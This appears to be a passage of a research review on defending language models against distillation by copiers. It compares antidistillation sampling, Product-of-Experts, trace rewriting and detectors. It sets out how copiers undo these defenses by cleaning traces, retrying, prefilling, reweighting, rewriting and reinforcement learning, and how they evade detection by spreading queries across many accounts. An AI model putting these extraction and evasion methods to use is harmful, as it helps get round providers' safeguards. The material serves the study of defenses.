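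Allouah and colleagues argue that researchers should report the student's accuracy, the cost of generation and the quality of the traces together. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how checkable the traces were on a five-point scale, and on a sample of 30 its ratings differed from a person's by an average of 0.4 points. Product-of-Experts, which mixes the teacher's predictions with a weaker model's, kept more traces checkable than antidistillation sampling did on both GSM8K and MATH. This advantage matters more to a customer than the half-point difference in the two methods' accuracy on GSM8K.

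### Serving costs

The defenses also differ in how much work they add to each reply. The table covers the main methods for language models, along with *ADS-C* (2026), which applies antidistillation sampling to image classifiers.

| Method | Extra work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Two proxy runs per token | 2.9 to 3.9 times the generation time |
| Product-of-Experts | One proxy run per token | 1.6 to 2.3 times the generation time |
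| CALA | A small adapter on each token | 1.2 times the generation time |
| DOGe | None after training | No separate figure |
| PART | A 1.5-billion-parameter model rewrites the trace | About 4% more computation for a large teacher |
| TARS | One teacher pass over the finished trace | No separate figure |
| ADS-C | Two runs of a small proxy per image | No separate figure |

Longer replies cause part of the delay. In the tests by Dao and colleagues, each batch took 3.5 times as long with antidistillation sampling as with the undefended teacher. Slower generation (465 tokens per second, compared with 829) accounts for a factor of only 1.8, which implies that the replies contained nearly twice as many tokens. A customer who pays by the token would pay for the extra text, including the repetitions. CALA's replies were only about 4% longer.

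Methods that edit a finished trace also add a delay, which the table doesn't include. The provider can't display the reasoning as the teacher generates it, although PART shortens the delay by editing one segment at a time.

### Who bears the loss

Hiding or altering a model's reasoning most directly hurts the people who read it. Xu and colleagues point out that users rely on models to solve problems and even make decisions for them, and that hiding the reasoning to prevent distillation makes this less transparent. Altered reasoning can be worse than hidden reasoning, because a reader may treat it as evidence for the answer. Dao and colleagues warn that their own kind of defense can reduce readability and trust if it is too strong.

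The defense would harm customers who have permission to train on a model's outputs, since an altered trace harms an authorized student as much as an unauthorized one. Savani and colleagues note that OpenAI, for example, has offered distillation as a service through its API. A provider would have to switch the defense off for such customers.

A defense that doesn't lower the quality of any single reply creates a different problem for outside researchers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged and controls the random numbers used to pick each token. The provider groups questions by meaning and counts how many each account has asked in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers. A customer with one account gets fresh randomness every time, but if 50 accounts each ask their first question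 in the same group, all 50 replies use the same random numbers and tend to resemble each other.

A copier with many accounts therefore collects less varied data. The researchers sent ten rewordings of each problem to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained students on the replies. On five math and programming tests, these students improved 56% to 81% as much as students trained on ordinary samples. The protection is modest and would probably shrink if the copier asked more varied questions.

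Diao and colleagues acknowledge that large academic evaluations that sent equivalent prompts from many accounts would suffer the same loss of variety. They recommend that providers offer approved access without the shared randomness. A research team that didn't know about the defense could mistake 50 related replies for 50 independent samples and be too confident about how often the model fails.

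### Altering replies only for suspected copiers

A provider can preserve output quality for most customers by altering replies only when an account looks suspicious. QUEEN, one of several such systems that Diao and colleagues review, starts distorting a model's logits once the pattern of an account's queries passes a threshold.

Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to copiers. Its detector catches 90 of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. Suppose also that the defense lowers accuracy by 10 points. If the provider alters its replies to everyone, every customer loses 10 points. If it alters them only for flagged accounts, honest customers lose an average of 0.1 points. But 999 honest accounts are flagged, which is about 92% of all flagged accounts, and each of those customers still loses the full 10 points.

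That loss may be larger than 10 points, because a provider that expects to affect only copiers has less reason to keep the defense mild. At the strongest setting of antidistillation sampling in the GSM8K tests above, the share of wrong answers rose from 11% to 34%. A customer who gets altered replies sees only that the model makes more mistakes, so unlike a customer whose account is blocked, they don't know there is a block to complain about. Asking the same question again could also make their account look more suspicious.

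The detector could also miss many copiers. Jiang argues that a provider can't distinguish a distillation query from a legitimate one. Detectors therefore look for patterns across an account, since a single query gives too little evidence. Diao and colleagues argue that a copier can spread its queries over many accounts that each look ordinary. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. A cautious detector would leave most of the replies collected by such a copier unaltered, and making it more sensitive would flag many more honest customers.

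## Does the damage survive a copier who cleans and selects the data?

A copier who receives only altered replies can still delete obvious junk, ask again when an answer is wrong, or give more weight to the replies that help most. Most tests of language-model defenses leave these steps out. According to Libon and colleagues, the tests of antidistillation sampling, DOGe, PART, trace rewriting and TARS, as well as the DistillGuard comparison, all involved sending each prompt once and training a student on whatever came back.

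A test on a copier who makes no effort to avoid the harm can make a defense look stronger than it is. This happened in research on adversarial examples, where defenses that had held up against fixed attacks failed against new attacks designed to beat them.

In one of the traces that Libon and colleagues collected, a teacher using antidistillation sampling was asked how many minutes a day Larry spends on his dog if he walks it for half an hour twice a day and feeds it for a fifth of an hour. The teacher correctly added 60 and 12 to get 72, then wrote the stray word "Palest" and repeated "xD" down the page. A passive student trains on all of that, but a copier who deletes the repetition has a complete and correct solution.

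### Three limits on a copier

Libon and colleagues argue that a claim about a defense means little until it specifies what the copier can do. They describe a copier by three limits:

- The query budget, *Q*, is the total number of replies the copier can obtain. It depends on money, rate limits and how well the copier avoids account monitoring.
- The data budget, *D*, is the number of different prompts the copier has. Good prompts are expensive to produce in large numbers.
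- The interface profile, *P*, covers what the copier can send and see. It includes the settings a customer can change, any filtering or summarizing by the provider, and whether token probabilities come back with the text.

Earlier tests treated the number of prompts a copier has and the number of queries it can make as one number, the size of the benchmark. But another reply to an old prompt costs much less than a good new prompt, so a copier may well have more queries than prompts and can use the extra queries to retry the same prompts. A copier with fewer queries than prompts has to choose which prompts to send.

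This framework treats work on the copier's own computers, such as cleaning text or training the student, as free because the provider can't restrict it. That is reasonable for deciding whether a copier can overcome a defense at all, but less suitable for judging a defense meant to make the copier's work more expensive.

### Cleaning the traces

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with the original teacher, proxy and student on 5,231 GSM8K prompts. They tried five strengths, all of which left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. Students trained on uncleaned replies from the stronger settings scored below the undistilled baseline.

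The researchers then deleted repeated characters, lines and phrases from the same replies, which required no extra queries or knowledge of the defense. This raised the students above the undistilled baseline at all five settings, so the replies had still contained useful training data.

More careful cleaning reduced the damage further. When GPT-4o mini picked out noisy words to delete but could not add any, the student's accuracy fell only about as much as the teacher's, so the provider lost about as much as the copier. Letting the student model rewrite the traces worked about as well at the milder settings, so a copier doesn't necessarily need a stronger model.

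Cleaning the data by deleting words to which the student assigned low probability made the results worse, perhaps because a student also assigns low probability to many instructive steps. Discarding traces with wrong answers helped only slightly, as did adding "hmm" and "wait" to reverse the effect of PART.

These results depend on the repetition and stray words that antidistillation sampling leaves, often at the start of a trace or between paragraphs. CALA leaves less visible noise, so simple deletion should help less against it. However, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* assumes a copier who trains in the standard way on the collected traces. Deletion can't restore sentences that TARS has removed.

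### Asking again

A copier can also use extra queries to replace bad replies. Libon and colleagues found that with an average of one query per prompt, this helped little more than cleaning alone, because each retry left another prompt unasked. Larger query budgets clearly helped. With at least twice as many queries as prompts, students trained on cleaned data from the three weakest settings were almost as accurate as students trained on ordinary samples.

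Retrying barely helped when the teacher used ordinary temperature sampling. This control suggests that the extra queries were undoing the defense, not just producing better training data in general.

The test favors the copier in one respect, because GSM8K comes with correct answers and the researchers therefore knew which replies to replace. A copier with new problems would need another way to spot errors, such as running the code in a reply or comparing several answers to the same question. Such checks are possible for many math and programming tasks but much harder for open-ended writing.

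### One extra interface option

Some services offer prefill, which lets a customer write the opening of the model's reply for the model to continue. DeepSeek offers it, while Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models. Libon and colleagues repeated their test with a single ordinary word prefilled at the start of every reply. Student accuracy rose by about another five percentage points at every query budget. With the larger budgets, the students almost fully recovered at all five settings.

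One word has such a large effect because antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's output most easily when the top tokens have similar probabilities. Suppose the penalties multiply the odds of a harmful token by *e*, about 2.7. If the harmful token starts at 45% and a good one at 55%, the harmful token rises to 69% and becomes the more likely output. If they start at 2% and 98%, the harmful token rises only to about 5%.

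Many words are plausible at the start of a reply. Fixing the first word makes the teacher more certain about what follows, and Libon and colleagues confirmed that the defense then changed the teacher's preferred token less often. Other options that make the teacher more certain might have a similar effect, but Libon and colleagues tested only this one. A provider that adds a feature to its service would therefore have to retest its defense.

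### The matched-utility budget

The results depend heavily on how many retries the copier gets, so a tester needs some principle for choosing the number. Libon and colleagues propose tying it to the harm that the defense does to honest customers. If altered replies are wrong more often, people who need a right answer will ask again. The provider has to allow those retries, so a test should assume that the copier retries as often. They call this the matched-utility budget:

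$$Q = D \times \mathbb{E}[\text{queries until a correct answer}]$$

Suppose a copier has 1,000 prompts, and the defended teacher finds some much harder than others.

| Prompts | Chance of a correct reply | Average queries until correct | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 1 | 600 |
| 300 | 50% | 2 | 600 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |

The matched-utility budget is 2,200 queries, or 2.2 per prompt. If every prompt were equally hard, the teacher's single-attempt accuracy of 76% would imply 1.3 queries per prompt (1 divided by 0.76). The budget is larger because the 100 hardest prompts account for three quarters of the retries. A stronger defense lowers the chances in the second column, which gives the copier a larger budget.

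In the GSM8K test, this budget brought students close to full recovery at the stronger settings, where twice as many queries as prompts had not been enough. Libon and colleagues estimated these results by interpolating between the budgets they had tested. They also counted only prompts that the teacher solved within 16 attempts, so the true matched-utility budget is larger than their figure. In the invented example, that rule would leave out about 19 of the hardest prompts and lower the estimate from 2.2 to about 1.75 queries per prompt.

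The budget assumes that honest customers know when an answer is wrong. A programmer whose code fails will try again, but someone who asks a tax question may believe the first reply. Such a customer makes fewer queries than the formula predicts and is worse off for it. If most customers were like that, a provider could cap retries more tightly without many complaints, but the customers' uncorrected errors would hardly count in the defense's favor.

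The comparison also does not hold at extreme settings. At one much higher strength, the teacher solved only 67% of prompts within 16 attempts. At the highest strength, querying up to four times per prompt made almost no difference because most replies were ruined, which would also make the service of little use to customers.

### A game between the teacher and the student

Allouah and colleagues studied a copier who sends no extra queries and leaves the text as it is, but decides how much each reply counts in training. They describe the contest as a minimax game, in which the provider tries to minimize the most that the copier can gain:

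$$\min_{p}\ \max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim r}\big[v(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)\le \varepsilon,\quad \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)\le \rho$$

*x* is a prompt, *y* is a reply, and *v* is the reply's value as training data. $p_0$ is the undefended teacher's distribution over replies, *p* is the defended teacher's, and *r* is the mix of replies the student effectively trains on after the copier weights them. The KL divergences are averages over all prompts.

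The first limit keeps the defended teacher close to the original, so it stays useful to customers. The second keeps the student's mix of replies close to what the defended teacher released. A copier can favor some replies over others but can't include one the teacher never gives. With ρ = 0, the student is passive and trains on the released mix unchanged.

Unlike the game that Hartman and colleagues described for TARS, this one has simple best responses, because the copier can only reweight. For a fixed defended teacher, the best mix is

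$$r(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

where η controls how selective the copier is. This mirrors the provider's rule, which multiplies each original probability by $e^{-\lambda v}$. If both sides measure value in the same way and η equals λ, the two factors cancel and the student is back to learning from the undefended teacher.

The earlier three-token example for antidistillation sampling shows the cancellation. The table treats each token as a complete reply whose value is the negative of its penalty.

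| Reply | Value | Undefended teacher | Defended, λ = 0.5 | Copier multiplies by | After reweighting, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 2.72 | 0.60 |
| Second | −1 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Third | −4 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

In practice, the copier's weighting only partly cancels the damage. The copier has a limited number of replies, and weighting can't recover useful ones that were never sampled. The two sides also measure a reply's value with different models, but this mostly favors the copier, who knows the student exactly and can update the scores as the student learns. The provider has to choose a proxy for the student in advance.

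Allouah and colleagues scored each trace by how much a small training step on it would reduce the student's loss on held-out problems from the same task. They then used these scores to weight the traces in each training batch. This takes extra computation and a set of held-out problems, but the copier doesn't need to know which defense the provider uses.

### The gap between passive and adaptive students

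The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Product-of-Experts (PoE) is the defense that mixes the teacher's predictions with a weaker model's.

| Benchmark | Defense | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2 | 57 | 56.7 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1 | 34 | 51.5 |
| GSM8K | PoE | 81.6 | 39 | 49.5 |
| MATH | None | 61.8 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
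| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2 | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| MATH | PoE | 60.1 | 9.0 | 12.9 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. The pattern on MATH is similar, though the numbers are small and the passive results under PoE varied widely between runs. Reweighting made almost no difference without a defense, so it doesn't seem to be a better way to train students in general.

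The ranking of the defenses also changes against an adaptive student. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling protects better than PoE by about five points when the student is passive, but PoE leads by two when the student is adaptive, a difference within the uncertainty of the results. Since PoE is also faster and leaves more readable traces, a provider would have little reason to choose antidistillation sampling. Allouah and colleagues don't claim that PoE is better in every respect.

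In a separate run on GSM8K, they also tested whether discarding bad traces would work as well, removing those that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated one token more than eight times in a row. This filtering raised the passive student's accuracy by only 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling and 5.5 under PoE. The adaptive student, which used all the traces, scored a further 15.7 and 12.7 points higher, respectively.

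This seems to conflict with the large benefit Libon and colleagues got from deleting repetition, but they removed only the repetition and kept the rest of the trace, including working like Larry's 60 + 12 = 72, whereas this filter discarded the whole trace. The remaining gap suggests that many harmful traces look clean, and that a score based on the student's own learning can find them when a simple rule can't.

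The gap persisted when Allouah and colleagues switched to the smaller 1.5-billion-parameter proxy. With antidistillation sampling retuned to keep the teacher at 82%, reweighting raised the student from 40% to 52%. They call their results a lower bound on what a copier could recover, because a real copier could combine reweighting with cleaning and retries. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* notes that these tests also stop before any RL.

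Reweighting needs good traces to favor, and some defenses leave hardly any. Allouah and colleagues examined the GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had rewritten with their best instruction and released. Of the 5,231 rewritten traces, 72% had five words or fewer, and the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2. The rewriting mostly removed the reasoning, and relied much less on obscure vocabulary than the instruction suggests. This probably explains why students trained on the rewritten traces scored close to students trained on answers alone. A copier can't recover the missing steps by cleaning or reweighting the text, but customers don't get those steps either.

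### Rewriting a deliberately bad style

A copier who can rewrite text may be able to undo defenses that change the style of an output but keep its content. *Antidistillation is Cheap* steers the teacher's responses to suspected copiers toward one of four styles: an informal scratchpad, an irrelevant digression, a false start that the teacher later corrects, or dense jargon. The style switches at random between requests so that a copier can't learn to recognize just one. On GSM8K, the mixture of styles lowered the accuracy of three students by roughly 9% to 11%, and a stronger Qwen3-8B student lost less.

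An older paraphrasing program failed to repair these traces. But when Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrote them in a plain, consistent style, students learned from them easily, even though the rewriting instructions didn't mention the four styles. Traces in some of the most disruptive styles became especially good training data after rewriting, apparently because they were long and contained more detail. The rewriter was larger than any of the students and may also have passed on some of its own skill.

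The researchers also tried altering only some of the replies in the training data. Students did markedly worse when at least 75% of the replies were altered, but about as well as with unaltered data when 50% or fewer were. A copier who gets half their replies unaltered, through undetected accounts, might therefore not need to clean the data.

### When raising the cost might be enough

Defenders can reply that they expected only to make copying harder, not impossible. *Antidistillation is Cheap* calls its method a low-cost deterrent that makes collecting and cleaning the data more expensive. Raising the copier's costs is an older idea than defenses for language models. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) leaves the outputs unchanged and makes each customer's computer solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. The puzzles get harder as the account's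 queries reveal more about the model, and the paper's measure of what they reveal rose up to seven times faster for attackers than for ordinary users. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) classes such methods as ways to control access and raise costs, and warns that altered responses may be vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

To support this reply, a defender has to measure how much more a copier must spend to reach the same student accuracy. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, measured this for classifiers that return a score for every class. Their method adds random noise to the scores that suspected copiers receive. A copier who sends the same image *M* times can average the replies, which divides the variance of the noise by *M*. In their test on CIFAR-100, the noise reduced the teacher to about 75% of its normal accuracy.

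| Queries per image | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 54.3 |
| 4 | 56.9 |
| 8 | 59.2 |
| 16 | 60.4 |

A student trained on undefended outputs scored 60.5%, so nearly matching it took about 16 times as many queries. Wang and colleagues consider students trained with four to eight times as many queries to be usable. The provider can also add the same noise each time an image is submitted, so that repeating a query returns the same scores. This held the student to 50.3% even with 16 queries per image, although a copier could still send slightly different versions of the image.

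Wang and colleagues proved that recovering the original scores of one image takes a minimum number of queries. They did not prove a minimum for training a student, which can average out noise across many images. Even with one query per image, the students avoided about 40% of the accuracy loss that the noise caused in the teacher. Wang and colleagues therefore describe their method as making copying harder without preventing it. They haven't tested it on freely written text.

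The evidence on cost is weaker for antidistillation sampling. Overcoming the milder settings took about twice as many queries as prompts. At an assumed price of 3 cents per reply, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported would cost $480,000, and doubling them would add another $480,000. A company training a frontier model could easily afford that. The larger risk to the copier might be that doubling the queries makes its accounts easier to detect, but none of these experiments measured that.

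The matched-utility result is a more serious problem for the cost argument. If a copier can recover with no more retries per prompt than an honest customer needs, the defense raises the price of a correct answer for both. A useful deterrent has to cost the copier much more than it costs customers. To show that a defense does this, researchers would need to add up the cost of queries, cleaning and extra training for the cheapest attack they can find, and report what customers lose at the same setting. Libon and colleagues add that the copier's budget should reflect the next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch. A defense that doubles the cost of copying would deter few people if the alternative costs a hundred times as much.

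The value of a delay also depends on how much copiers rely on distillation. Presenting the work of Savani and colleagues, Kolter said it is valuable for closed models to stay ahead of open ones for at least a period, so that people can understand their capabilities. If so, even a few months could justify an imperfect defense. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on frontier models' outputs helps Chinese laboratories but is far from the main source of their progress, and that losing access wouldn't hamper them much. On that view, making distillation more expensive would delay them little. An experiment on grade-school math can't settle this, because it doesn't measure how much longer a well-funded laboratory would need to build a comparable model without the outputs.

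## Does the damage survive further training, and could any readable output resist it?

Almost all the tests described so far ended once the student had trained on the teacher's outputs. A company building a competitive model would probably continue with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the student tries to solve problems and a program rewards its correct answers. The program checks against an answer key or runs the student's code, so the teacher's owner can't tamper with the reward. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue that researchers should also test defenses after RL.

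### Why a copier would add RL

They trained small open models on the same math questions with distillation, with RL, and with distillation followed by RL. The table gives average accuracy in percent on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, whose problems are about as hard as those in MATH-500.

| Student | Before training | Distillation | RL | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
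| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The combination did best every time, though for the Qwen models it beat RL alone by only 0.5 to 1.3 points. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes fine-tuning followed by RL as common practice when developers can score answers reliably, and notes that it typically gives the best reported results.

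Distillation helps here because RL can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose one model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and never solves a hard one, while another solves the easy problem 50% of the time and the hard one 5% of the time. On a single attempt, the first model averages 45% and the second 27.5%. If only one of 128 attempts has to be correct, the first averages 50% and the second over 99%. More RL can raise the 5%, but it can't raise a chance of zero because there are no correct attempts to reward. Similarly, Javaheri and colleagues found that RL raised accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k (the chance that at least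 one of *k* attempts is correct) more at high *k*.

They explain this by comparing what each method minimizes. Let $p_S$ be the student's distribution over answers and $p_T$ the teacher's. Distillation minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)$, which becomes large when the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher writes. RL with a bonus for varied answers minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p^*), \qquad p^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

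where $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β sets the size of the bonus. A distilled student therefore tries to cover everything in the teacher's text, including any nonsense that a defense put there. In RL, the teacher's text plays no part.

That suggests how RL could undo the damage. Suppose a student of a defended teacher works cleanly on 30% of its attempts and gets 80% of those right. On the rest it drifts into nonsense and gets 20% right, for an overall accuracy of 38%. A simplified model of RL multiplies the probability of each habit by *e* raised to its success rate in each round, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. After five rounds, the student works cleanly about 90% of the time and its accuracy is 74%.

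A bad habit that still leads to correct answers can survive reinforcement learning (RL). One model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, often answered by writing Python code and making up the code's output. Its answers were right often enough that RL reinforced the habit, while distillation removed it. This was the only model in the main comparison for which distillation beat RL, by 84.7% to 79.3%.

### Antidistillation sampling after RL

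Javaheri and colleagues then tested antidistillation sampling on a Qwen2.5-0.5B student, using a Qwen2.5-1.5B teacher that had already been trained with RL. They used three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original level. In an appendix, they repeated the two weaker settings with a Llama-3.2-3B student and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the same three benchmarks.

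| Teacher used before RL | Qwen student, before RL | Qwen student, after RL | Llama student, before RL | Llama student, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Defended, 10% loss | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Defended, 30% loss | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Defended, 86% loss | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

For the Qwen student, RL erased the damage from the two weaker settings. The remaining differences are too small to matter, since a nearly identical undefended run elsewhere in the paper ended at 41.6%. But RL without any teacher reached 40.3%, so even the undefended teacher added almost nothing, and the result is weak evidence of whether the copier kept the benefit of the teacher's knowledge. Minerva Math is a slightly better test of that, because RL alone reached 36.9% there, while students of the undefended teacher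 and of the two mildly defended ones all finished between 39.2% and 39.4%.

The strongest setting did lasting damage, but it left the teacher hardly usable. Even at a lower strength, when asked for the price of a soda, a larger teacher answered 45 cents instead of 90, then started reciting instructions for a math teacher. Someone copying the teacher could also see that distillation had made the student much worse, discard it and run RL on the model they started from.

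The Llama results show the opposite. The mildest defense lowered the student's score by 1.4 points before RL and by 5.6 points after it. Both defended students also finished below the one trained with RL alone, although that baseline appears to come from a run on easier questions. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the students may have had a worse teacher, but acknowledge that the defense can work in some cases. "Easily break" is too strong a summary, because one student recovered and the other did not.

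The two experiments better support the narrower claim that a student's score right after distillation poorly predicts its final score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found the same thing without any defense, in hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of Llama-3-8B models, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL. In another test, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on the shortest solutions improved fastest during fine-tuning but ended up behind after RL. Pass@k at high *k* predicted scores after RL much better. Researchers who can't run RL could report it alongside accuracy for students of a defended teacher.

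The damage also depends on how the copier trains the student. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 queries per method to copy a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*. Antidistillation sampling hurt students whose training data came from generated follow-up questions. It had little effect on students trained directly on the replies to a fixed set of questions, or on students trained to prefer the teacher's replies to their own. Trace rewriting did modest but more consistent damage.

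All the students that went through both distillation and RL in the Javaheri study had at most 3 billion parameters, and every test was on math problems with known answers. RL helps a copier less when they want a teacher's skill at something no program can score, such as judging an essay. It also takes more compute than any other part of training after the initial training on text. A defense that forced a copier to run more RL would still increase the compute needed for copying, but these experiments don't measure that increase.

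### The argument from shared meaning

Javaheri and colleagues also report that, after RL, students trained with the help of commercial models' reasoning summaries did about as well as students trained on the full traces. From this they develop a more general argument against altering replies one at a time:

1. To be useful, a reply has to carry the meaning of the reasoning behind it.
2. A copier can restate any text that carries this meaning as training data, and RL makes up for small imperfections.
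3. So a defense that works on single replies probably can't protect the teacher and keep its replies useful.

In their example, a researcher asks for a mathematical proof as part of a project, and a copier asks for the same proof as training data. Leaving out steps would harm both.

A proof has to include its reasoning to be useful, but not every reply does. If someone only wants to know how many airplane seats stay empty, a provider can give the number and hide the reasoning. For many of the tasks that customers pay the most for, though, they need the full work, such as a program that runs or a contract that a lawyer can check. That work contains most of what a student model would need to learn from it.

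People and training algorithms also use text differently. PART, which removes self-talk and puts conclusions first, relies on this difference. Its traces lowered students' scores, although most readers found them about as informative as the originals. This is only an apparent counterexample to the argument, because those students trained on the traces without rewriting them first. Rewriting can undo a defense that changes only the form of the text. For example, a copier could ask another language model to put the working back in its usual order.

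### What restating costs

Rewriting the teacher's replies probably takes little computation compared with RL. An RL run that generates eight answers to each question and goes through the questions ten times produces 80 solutions per question, whereas rewriting produces one.

Errors introduced by rewording could be a bigger problem. Liu, Zhao and colleagues reworded replies before training students on them, using either a paraphrasing program from 2023 or translation into French and back. The original replies contained hidden marks for tracing copies, which aren't meant to make students less capable, so the experiment mainly shows how much rewording itself lowers students' performance. Students trained on the marked replies scored 56–60% on a mixture of tasks. Paraphrasing lowered this to 56–57%, and translation to 49–51%. The students' replies also became much less similar to the teacher's.

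How much is lost depends on the rewriter, as it did with the four deliberately awkward writing styles described earlier. Even a good rewriter has to follow the reasoning to restate it. If a teacher solves a problem that none of the copier's models can solve, and skips steps as an expert would, a rewriter may fill the gaps with mistakes, which RL can correct only if the copier can check the results. Restating is therefore least reliable where the teacher is furthest ahead, which is also where its outputs are most valuable. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their results hold for much larger models.

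A provider can also refuse a whole subject. Anthropic prevents its Claude Fable 5 model from answering cybersecurity questions. This reportedly stopped a rival that wanted to use Claude's answers to improve its own model's hacking skills, according to Javaheri and colleagues, who cite Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The refusal works on single replies and doesn't require the provider to guess who is asking, but it also makes the model less useful to security researchers with honest purposes. Few companies could refuse mathematics or programming in general.

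The argument is convincing against defenses that keep all of a reply's content and change only its wording. It doesn't rule out a partial defense that makes replies a little less useful to readers but harms the copier more. Whether such a defense is possible depends on the subject and the copier's tools, so researchers have to measure both effects.

### The experience with protected artwork

Artists faced a similar problem a few years earlier. Anyone can fine-tune an image generator on a handful of an artist's pictures to imitate the artist's style. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth are tools that make small changes to a picture before the artist publishes it. The changes are meant to spoil the fine-tuning while being hard for people to see.

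In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested the three tools on ten artists. They fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected pictures by each artist, then asked people to compare its images with those of a generator trained on unprotected pictures. People would prefer the images from the protected pictures 50% of the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

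Glaze did poorly even before anyone tried to defeat it. People preferred the images from models fine-tuned on Glaze-protected pictures 30% of the time, whereas the tool's own evaluation implied at most 10%. The difference probably came from small changes in the fine-tuning program, which artists can't control. When the researchers first cleaned the pictures with ordinary image-processing tools, the median preference rate across artists rose above 40% for all three protections. New versions of Glaze and Mist also failed. A later Glaze update addressed the methods in the study, but it couldn't protect pictures already online.

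Cleaning has since become easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, defeated six kinds of image protection by asking general-purpose image models to remove noise. The attack required no knowledge of how each protection worked, and more capable models did better. The researchers also tried redesigning two protections to resist the attack, but the models still removed the changes.

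Protecting text is similar to protecting art in some ways. Artists and AI providers both have to choose a protection before they release their material, and a copier who has saved it can wait for better tools. A protection tuned to one training method may fail against another. General-purpose models also get better at redrawing a picture or rewriting a passage without being told how it was altered.

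But an image protection is supposed to leave the picture looking the same to people, so everything a forger wants is still visible. A text defense can remove content, though readers lose it too. A provider can also change its defense for all future replies, whereas an artist can't revise a picture that others have already downloaded. A forger may need only 18 public pictures, but a company copying a language model may need millions of replies and has to request them from the provider, which gives the provider a chance to notice.

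### Judging groups of queries

For this reason, Javaheri and colleagues recommend defenses that analyze many related queries together. These could also catch copying that altered reasoning wouldn't affect, such as using a closed model to grade another model's answers during RL. One such defense, the shared-randomness method of Diao and colleagues, doesn't need to detect copiers, but most of the research focuses on recognizing them. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic's warning signs included high volume, repetitive prompts and a focus on a narrow set of abilities.

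Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a batch of 1,500 queries with the provider's ordinary traffic. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here *x* and *x′* are queries from the new batch, *y* and *y′* are ordinary queries, *k* measures how similar two queries are in meaning, and the bars mean averages over pairs. If the batch is ordinary, all three averages are about the same and the result is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the batch, 0.3 within ordinary traffic and 0.2 between the two, the result is 0.5.

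The detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary batches. It caught every batch made up entirely of copying queries, 94% of batches where a tenth of the queries were copying queries, and 59% where a twentieth were. But Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that this detector and a similar one mostly missed copying that used natural-looking questions from a fixed collection.

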